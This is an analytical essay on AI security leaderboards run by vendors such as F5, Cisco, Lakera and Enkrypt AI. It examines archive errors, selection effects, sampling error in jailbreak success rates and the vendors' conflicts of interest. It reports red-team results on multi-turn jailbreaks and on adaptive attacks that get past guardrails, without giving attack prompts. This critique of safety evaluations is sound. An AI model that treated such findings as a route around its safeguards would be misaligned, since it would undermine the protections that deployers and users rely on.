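New attacks affect models differently, so one reference model wouldn't be enough. Between March and August 2025, Phi-4 lost 8.4 points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B lost 2.5. If a vendor published the scores of four or five reference models every month, whether or not they made the top ten, readers could see roughly how much harder the test had become.

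Phi-4's capability score has fallen much further, from 75.9% in February 2025 to 4.9% in August 2026. The fall probably reflects harder tests, since F5 and CalypsoAI openly replaced the capability benchmarks with more difficult ones in May and July 2025. A drop in CASI should likewise be attributed to changes in the test rather than in the model until F5 rules that out.

### Errors in the archive

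The CASI table labelled February 2026 is a copy of April's. All ten rows match to the last digit, and the table is dated 3 February but includes models, such as GPT-5.4, that weren't out yet.

A few of the real February scores survive elsewhere. F5 Labs' *AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than AI Security* (2026) gives GLM-4.7 a CASI of 43.8, and F5 gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 98.06. Claude Haiku 4.5's February score can be worked out from F5's statement that its score varied by 1.62 points between February and May. Its scores for March, April and May were 96.90, 98.30 and 98.32, a range of only 1.42, so February must have been the highest or lowest of the four. F5's March commentary says that Anthropic's models had slipped slightly since February, so February was the highest, at 96.90 + 1.62 = 98.52, whereas the archive has 98.30.

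The March 2025 table has a similar fault. All eleven models carried over from February have new CASI scores but kept their February risk-to-performance and cost-of-security figures. CalypsoAI had not recalculated those columns, which explains why Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same risk-to-performance figure despite very different CASI scores.

The August 2025 "top ten" lists only nine models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is missing. It scored 85.73 in July and 84.89 in September, so it would probably have ranked third in August.

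More seriously, F5 must have reused old results in its ARS tables. Phi-4's ARS is 87.34 in all twelve tables from July 2025 to June 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5's is 94.57 in eight tables in a row. The August 2025 table is identical to July's, and the ten scores for February 2026 are the same as January's. The attackers in the ARS tests adapt to each reply, so a new test would take a different course and would almost never give the same score to two decimal places.

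There's nothing wrong with reusing old scores, since repeating an expensive test on an unchanged model may not be worth the money. But F5 puts a new date on each table without marking which scores are old. Phi-4's twelve identical scores may all come from a single test, yet a reader could easily take them as proof that the model is exceptionally stable.

Scores changed when new results appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ARS of 98.05 in every table from December 2025 to March 2026, but 88.71 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 95.01 to 88.62. Anthropic's 4.5 models ranked Opus, Sonnet, Haiku in March and Haiku, Opus, Sonnet in August. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that ARS is less stable than it looks in the archive.

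Better records could settle many of these questions. *CASI and ARS AI Leaerboards*, F5 Labs' description of its repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, says that the data behind the leaderboards is public so that others can analyse it independently. The page shows four commits (saved sets of changes) and no numbered releases. Monthly releases that gave the date F5 tested each model would let readers separate new results from old ones.

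### What a top ten leaves out

The first two editions of CalypsoAI's leaderboard listed every model the company had scored, or at least a dozen. In April 2025 it cut the list to ten, explaining that a leaderboard should highlight the leaders. This makes the archive a poor guide to stability, because a model that falls out of the top ten disappears from the list.

The average change in scores between April and May 2026 depends heavily on whether models that dropped off the list are counted. The six models on both lists changed by an average of −0.2 points. Including MiniMax M2.5 and Grok 4.20, which dropped off, makes the average −6.5 points. Their May scores are public only because F5 wrote about them. The other two models that dropped off, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3 Nano, have no May scores on the board, so the average for all ten models could be worse.

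A model's absence from a list doesn't prove that its score fell. F5 Labs says models also enter and leave the lists because developers launch new ones or retire old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 98.43 in April 2026 and 98.15 in May would have placed it first and second, but neither month's list includes it. GPT-5.4 was fourth in May, missed the next three lists and was fourth again in November. Its score would have had to fall 31 points to keep it off June's list.

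These omissions raise other models' ranks. MiniMax M2.5 was eighth in April, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have ranked above it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 should have too, if F5 tested them that month, because their scores changed too little between February and May for either to have fallen below 86.44. With all three on the list, M2.5 would have been eleventh.

The ARS list changed even more abruptly. Seven of the ten models listed in July 2026 were missing in August, including Claude Sonnet 5, which had led with 98.26. Its score would have had to drop by more than 15 points for it to fall below tenth place. Older models such as Phi-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 returned. Comparing a model's ARS rank between those two months is close to meaningless because most of its competitors were different.

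F5's trend chart has the same weakness. According to F5 Labs, each line follows a provider's best model in that month's top ten. A steady line for Anthropic can therefore include several different models, and a gap in Qwen's line means only that no Qwen model made the top ten that month.

### How much of a gap is chance

Even if a vendor changed nothing between two tests, the scores would differ a little. This difference is easiest to calculate for Cisco's 2025 study, because Chang and colleagues give both the number of prompts and a plain success rate.

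They sent 1,024 single messages to each model. Phi-4 had an ASR of 6.35%, or 65 successes, and GLM-4.5-Air had 7.42%, or 76. The standard error, which measures how much a rate typically varies from one random sample of prompts to another, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of prompts. The formula gives standard errors of 0.76 percentage points for Phi-4 and 0.82 for GLM. The standard error of the difference is √(0.76² + 0.82²) = 1.12 points, and doubling it gives a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The gap between the models is only 1.07 points, so the data are consistent with anything from GLM being 1.1 points safer to Phi-4 being 3.3 points safer. If the two models were equally resistant, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

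GPT-OSS-20b had the same rate as Phi-4, so the three models should share first place on this test. Chang and colleagues suggest using at least 4,096 prompts in future work. Using 4,096 would halve the margin to 1.1 points, still slightly more than the gap. A gap of this size would exceed the margin with about 4,300 prompts per model.

A paired test can compare two models more precisely than an ordinary comparison with the same number of prompts. It gives both models identical prompts and counts only those where one model failed and the other resisted. Very easy or very hard prompts usually produce the same result for both models, so they don't help show which is safer and only add noise to an ordinary comparison.

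How much this helps depends on how many of the successful attacks worked on both models. Each row below uses Cisco's totals of 65 and 76 with an invented overlap.

| Worked on both models | Worked only on Phi-4 | Worked only on GLM-4.5-Air | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 71 | 38% |
| 40 | 25 | 36 | 20% |
| 60 | 5 | 16 | 3% |

An overlap of 5 is about what chance would produce, so pairing adds nothing. With an overlap of 60, the same 11-attack gap is fairly good evidence that Phi-4 is safer. Cisco drew its prompts at random from a private database and doesn't make clear whether every model received the same 1,024. If they did, Cisco could publish the two middle columns for any pair of models without revealing any prompts.

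Repeating a test on the same prompts measures how much a model's replies vary by chance. Lakera does this in b3, while Chang and colleagues leave it for later work. Repeats can't replace more prompts, because a hundred runs of the same narrow set would give a very precise result for that set alone.

F5's larger tests have less random error, but not as little as their size suggests. If the 10,000 prompts that CalypsoAI generated in August 2025 were all independent, an ASR of 10% would have a margin of only 0.6 points. But they came from at most 20 methods, and a model that falls for one prompt is likely to fall for others that use the same method. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

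effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of prompts per method and r measures how alike the results within a method are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 500 prompts per method and a modest r of 0.1, the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 196 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 4 points. This is only a rough guide to the error in CASI, which is a weighted index. It suggests that MiniMax M2.5's fall of 29 points is too large to be due to chance, but that a change of two or three points when F5 brings in new methods could be.

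Within a single month, chance matters less if every model gets the same prompts, because no model gets an easier set. It still matters when scores are very close. On F5 Labs' November 2026 board, the models in fourth to ninth place are within 1.43 points of one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score moved by more than that, 1.98 points, during what F5 described as a stable period.

A vendor can estimate how certain each model's place is by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of prompts at random from the ones it used, allowing repeats, ranks the models on that set, and does this a thousand times. Because prompts that use the same jailbreak method are similar, it should draw all of a method's prompts together. It can then publish the range of places each model usually takes. Qwen 3.8-Max is sixth on the November board, but a range of fourth to ninth would probably describe its position better.

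## What the vendors sell and how that could shape the rankings

The companies that decide how harsh a leaderboard's tests should be also sell protection against the attacks those tests use. A reader who decides from a ranking that a model is too risky on its own is a likely customer for red teaming, guardrails or both.

| Publisher | What it sells | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| F5 Labs, formerly CalypsoAI | Red teaming and guardrails, alongside F5's network-security products | F5, which bought CalypsoAI in September 2025 |
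| Cisco | AI Defense, which tests models and adds guardrails | Cisco, which bought Robust Intelligence, an AI security startup, in 2024 |
| Lakera | Lakera Red for red teaming, Lakera Guard as a guardrail | Check Point, a security company that announced the purchase in September 2025 |
| SPLX | Red teaming and prompt hardening | Zscaler, a cloud-security company that announced the purchase in November 2025 |
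| Promptfoo | A red-teaming tool, free as open source, with a paid version for companies | OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026 |
| Enkrypt AI | Sentry, for red teaming and guardrails | Private startup |

Chang and colleagues ran their study of eight open-weight models on AI Validation, a part of AI Defense that Cisco sells together with guardrails. They state in the abstract that the findings should inform readers about "the value of professional AI security solutions". When Cisco tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2026, it wrote after the results, "This is precisely the challenge that Cisco AI Defense was built to address."

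Lakera calls its risk index "independent" and, on the same page, credits it to the people behind Lakera Guard and Lakera Red. The index is independent of the companies that make the models, but Lakera has a commercial interest in the market for guardrails.

Some vendors also keep part of their results for customers. In March 2025, CalypsoAI offered users of its red-teaming product extra data on where each model was vulnerable and how to reduce the risk, while everyone else got only the scores. A month later it cut the public list to ten models, so someone considering an open model outside the top ten may find no score. On Cisco's board, by contrast, anyone can look up more than 100 models and see which kinds of attack worked on each.

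### The argument that sales bias the scores

The suspicion that these businesses distort their rankings rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A vendor earns more when buyers distrust bare models.
2. The vendor chooses the attacks, the judge, the weights and what to display.
3. Outsiders can't check those choices.
4. The published scores therefore make models look more dangerous than they are.

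Vendors profit from distrust of language models only up to a point, because a buyer who believed that nothing could make a model safe wouldn't deploy one or need a guardrail. The most profitable message is that models are useful, unsafe on their own, and acceptable with the vendor's product around them.

Cisco recommended layers of protection outside the model in both of its studies, although the results were very different. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average against the eight open-weight models it tested. Against the 15 closed models in its May 2026 report, the simple average was 27.5%. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), the second study's findings are meant to inform AI Defense. Cisco describes even the lowest rate among the closed models, 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, as a meaningful risk,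 and it names no rate low enough for a company to do without the extra layers.

The advice is sensible, since one successful attack can do serious damage. But it would have been the same whatever the tests had found. If 8% and 93% both lead to the same purchase, a vendor has little reason to inflate the figure, and this weakens the case that the numbers are biased.

Cisco's procurement advice is closer to a sales pitch, because it recommends a kind of test that Cisco sells. It suggests that buyers ask developers for both single-turn and multi-turn success rates and, if they can't get them, commission independent multi-turn tests before approving a model.

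### How much freedom a vendor has

Cisco's results for gpt-oss-20b show how much a vendor's choices can change a score. In November 2025, Chang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 6.35% for single messages and 39.66% for conversations. In its 2026 test of the gpt-oss family, Cisco reported 14.17% and 79.59% for the same model.

Both rates roughly doubled. The multi-turn rates for the four models in the newer test are consistent with a sample of 98 conversations per model. That would give a margin of error of about 8 points for gpt-oss-20b, so chance can't explain a rise of 40 points. Cisco must have changed the attacks, the attacker, the judge or the model's settings. Its article mentions the earlier study but doesn't compare the figures. On Cisco's leaderboard scale, the change would take gpt-oss-20b from 77 ("Good") to 53 ("Fair").

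Both results could be honest. A tester who wants to find weaknesses will naturally look for attacks that work, as Cisco did. Cisco warns readers that its rates describe its own set of prompts and don't estimate how often attacks succeed in the real world.

Choosing harder attacks usually changes models' scores more than their ranking. Suppose a vendor starts with 1,000 prompts, of which 40 work on model A and 80 on model B. It then drops 600 prompts that worked on neither. The ASR rises from 4% to 10% for A and from 8% to 20% for B, but B still fails twice as often as A. To reverse the order, the vendor would have to favour attacks that B resists better than A, and a general wish to sell guardrails gives it no reason to prefer either model.

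Companies that run open-weight models have to supply their own protection, so a guardrail vendor could gain by making open models look worse than closed ones. F5's results don't fit that incentive well, because three open models made its top ten in August 2026. Cisco has published a harsh report on closed models too.

Vendors also have business ties to the developers they rank. Cisco advertises its use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos for red teaming within AI Defense, and Cisco's *Shields up* mentions access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic's models dominated Cisco's leaderboard when it opened, but they also led F5's, and Claude Fable 5 later withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so favouritism isn't needed to explain Cisco's result. But if Cisco starts using Mythos to write attacks for the leaderboard, it should disclose that, because attacks written by a Claude model might work better or worse on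 other Claude models than on Qwen or GLM.

### What outsiders can check

Lakera's b3 benchmark, built with the UK's AI Security Institute, is more open than any other vendor's ranking. Bazinska and colleagues released the benchmark, a dataset of attacks and the evaluation code, and submitted their paper to ICLR 2026, which uses outside reviewers. Anyone can check the method for mistakes, although the strongest attacks remain private.

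Lakera's AI Model Risk Index is a separate test, and none of that scrutiny covers it. Lakera publishes a brief explanation of the index and invites readers to sign up for the full methodology. A buyer who has heard that Lakera's work was peer reviewed could easily assume that the index was too.

According to Sambamoorthy and colleagues, Cisco has a public methodology page that explains how it calculates its scores and lists its quality checks. Ortiz counted this openness as a key advantage of the leaderboard, but it doesn't extend to the verdicts on the models' replies. For its May 2026 report, Cisco used the success-or-failure labels already in its data and didn't judge the replies again. It gives no figure for how often its labellers agree, and leaves details of the mix of human and automated review to the team's separate methodology.

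F5 does not publish the weights it uses to calculate CASI scores, so nobody outside the company can recompute a score. Readers can still use its archive to spot errors and likely changes in the test.

Outsiders can therefore check more than the third premise implies, but they can rarely check whether an individual attack succeeded. To solve this without publishing its prompts, a vendor could let a body such as the UK institute run a random sample of them on a few open models, judge the replies independently and report how often it agreed with the vendor. Open weights make this easier because both sides can test identical files.

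### Do the scores lean towards alarm?

F5's leaderboard doesn't seem designed to frighten buyers. Scores were much lower in June and July 2026, but all ten models on its August CASI board scored above 89, and so did all ten on F5 Labs' board that November.

F5 has also exaggerated how secure a model is. In November 2025, F5 Labs credited Claude Haiku 4.5 with "perfect security" for a CASI score of 95.89.

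A top ten is weak evidence, though, because it includes only the best of the 31 models that F5 ranked in August. CASI also has no natural scale, so nobody outside F5 can tell whether a model that scores 89 is safe enough for a bank.

The text around the scores is more alarming than the scores themselves. CalypsoAI introduced its March 2025 leaderboard by claiming to have proven that the world's major AI models are vulnerable, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.94 in the table below. Cisco writes in the subtitle of its May 2026 report that closed models "collapse" under repeated attempts. This fairly describes Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro, but only 16.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against the median model of the 15.

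There is little evidence that bias distorts the vendors' rankings, but quite good evidence that vendors present their results one-sidedly. Enkrypt AI's report on an open-weight model from DeepSeek is a clear example of one-sided presentation.

### "11x more likely": Enkrypt AI on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, its open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. On 31 January, Enkrypt AI (2025) said in a press release that R1 was 11 times more likely to generate harmful content than OpenAI's o1. In the same release, the company described itself as the world's leading AI security and compliance platform.

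Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives the full results, comparing R1 with three closed models on five tests. For harmful content, the testers hid each request inside a story and also used a more advanced method that revised the prompt based on the model's replies. The middle columns of the table show R1's failure rate as a multiple of each other model's.

| Test | Attacks that worked on R1 | Compared with o1 | Compared with Claude 3 Opus | Compared with GPT-4o | Headline |
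|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83% | Similar | 3 | Similar | 3 times Claude 3 Opus |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 4 times o1 |
| Harmful content | 45% | 11 | 6 | 2.5 | 11 times o1 |
| Chemical, biological and cyber weapons | 13% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 times o1 and Claude 3 Opus |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 2.5 | Claude produced almost none | 4.5 | 4 times GPT-4o |

Enkrypt changed the comparison model from one headline to the next, each time picking the one that made R1 look worst, except on toxicity, where Claude's rate was too close to zero to give a usable ratio. If it had used GPT-4o throughout, the headlines would have been 2.5 times for harmful content, 1.25 times for insecure code and no difference in bias.

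A ratio also doesn't show the baseline. If R1 produced harmful content in 45% of tests and that was 11 times o1's rate, o1 failed about 4% of the time. R1's rate was 2.5 times GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o failed about 18% of the time. R1 was clearly the worst of the four, but much of the "11x" comes from how rarely o1 failed.

Enkrypt's leaderboard now calculates its risk score by averaging results from the same five tests. Applying that method to the 2025 figures gives scores of about 45 for R1, 34 for GPT-4o, 22 for o1 and 14 for Claude 3 Opus, if bias levels described as "similar" are treated as equal. By this later measure, R1 was about twice as risky as o1.

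Enkrypt doesn't state how many prompts it used, which matters because o1's failure rate, the baseline for the comparison, is so low. With 100 prompts per model, 45 failures for R1 and four for o1 would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 4 to 30. With 1,000 prompts, the range would shrink to about 8 to 15. R1 would be less safe than o1 in either case, but only the larger sample would justify a headline figure as specific as 11. Enkrypt also doesn't say how it ran R1, so readers can't tell whether filters protected only some of the models.

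The claims grew stronger on their way to the public. Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), an article that Enkrypt wrote, presents the results as a dark turn in the race between the US and China. It differs from the report in several places:

- The report puts R1 in the bottom 20th percentile for toxic content on Enkrypt's leaderboard. In the article, this becomes the bottom 20th percentile "for AI safety".
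- The article describes the insecure-code result as a tendency to produce functional hacking tools. The report's printed example is a short program that stays in memory after it finishes, written for DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. Ordinary utilities used the same technique.
- The article describes one reply as a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations. In the report, that reply explains recruitment tactics and presents itself as help in countering them.
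- The article gives the weapons result as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Enkrypt's queries covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

The printed examples may not be typical, and some unpublished replies may have been much worse. But a company choosing a few examples for a report would normally pick ones that support its case.

Enkrypt deserves credit for some things. o1 was a natural comparison for R1 because the two were competing reasoning models. The company published all the ratios in the table, rounded 4.5 down to 4 in two headlines and accepted that R1 might suit narrow uses. The web version of Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) also discloses that R1's bias was similar to that of GPT-4o and o1, though this appears far down the page from the headline ratios. Capacity's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* included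 this milder finding, while Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* repeated the headline ratios.

Other tests support the direction of Enkrypt's result but not the size of its ratio. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked. OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26% of the time, so R1 was less than 4 times as vulnerable. That ratio is smaller than Enkrypt's, but the gap between the models was larger, at 74 percentage points compared with about 41.

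CalypsoAI's leaderboard for March 2025 shows how a different set of comparison models would have changed R1's standing. R1 scored 52.91, behind GPT-4o at 68.44 but far ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 29.18 and GPT-4o-mini at 24.25. A vendor could have used those results to announce that a free Chinese model was safer than several American ones.

Enkrypt ended its report with a checklist that recommends further safety training for the model, then continuous red teaming, guardrails and monitoring. Enkrypt sells most of these, but they are also reasonable measures for anyone deploying a model that fails 45% of harmful-content tests.

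### When a model developer owns the tester

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to closing conditions, and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform for running AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the terms. Investors had valued Promptfoo at $119 million the year before, according to PitchBook data in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo to its users.

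This creates a different conflict of interest from F5's or Cisco's. A guardrail vendor gains if buyers worry about every model, whereas OpenAI gains if they worry about its competitors' models. A bias in OpenAI's favour would therefore change the order of models in a ranking as well as their scores. Promptfoo's four reports from 2025 covered models from Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek but none from OpenAI. The same selection would look bad now, but Promptfoo published those reports months before the deal, so they aren't evidence of favouritism.

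*Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, argues that companies using models from several developers may come to see Promptfoo as biased towards OpenAI, even though the tool still works with other developers' models. It suggests SPLX as one neutral alternative. SPLX's owner, Zscaler, doesn't compete with Qwen or Claude, so SPLX is neutral between models, but Zscaler sells AI security and therefore benefits if customers think models need protection.

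Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, addressed the question of neutrality when they announced the sale in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. They promised to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting a range of providers and models. The open code is the stronger safeguard. If a future version were harder on Kimi than on GPT, anyone could show it by reading the attacks and grading instructions and running both models. F5's and Cisco's customers can't check those companies' tests this way.

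Academic critics have a broader complaint about incentives. In its May 2026 report, Cisco cites a survey of 210 AI safety benchmarks that found rewards for gaming the results and a culture that values impressive claims over careful assessment. It also cites work by Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing", in which a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is. Cisco uses both to criticize older single-turn benchmarks. It acknowledges limits in its own tests, including that the rank order could change if it reran them, but it doesn't discuss whether a company that sells guardrails has misaligned incentives of its own.

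### If the vendors stopped

Security vendors produce much of the public evidence on open models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is more careful than any leaderboard, but it covers only one release. FAR.AI's first ranking covered only closed models. F5 and Cisco keep adding new open models to their leaderboards.

Chang and colleagues found that three developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not address safety or security in the technical reports for the models the researchers tested. Zhipu, now Z.ai, did test GLM-4.5 on safety benchmarks and acknowledged that the model had room for improvement.

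Developers have the opposite incentive from the vendors. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests of gpt-oss-20b found that it refused 96.0% to 98.2% of the time, a failure rate of 1.8% to 4.0%. Cisco's first single-turn test found a failure rate of 6.35%. Chang and colleagues describe the two results as closely aligned, but Cisco's rate is between 1.6 and 3.5 times OpenAI's. The difference is in the direction that suits each company's business, but the tests used different prompts, so this may be a coincidence.

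The vendors' biggest omission is their own guardrail products. They rank models without guardrails, and none of the leaderboards shows how much a guardrail would help. Cisco expects deployed systems with proper controls to have "significantly lower" attack success rates than the bare gpt-oss models, but it gives no figures. Figures would be useful because Nasr and colleagues, using adaptive attacks, got past most of the defences they tested.

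A vendor could run its existing attacks on a few open models with its guardrail off and then on, let the attacker adapt in both cases, and publish both attack success rates. It should also report how many ordinary requests the guardrail blocked, since a filter that blocks everything would score perfectly against attacks.
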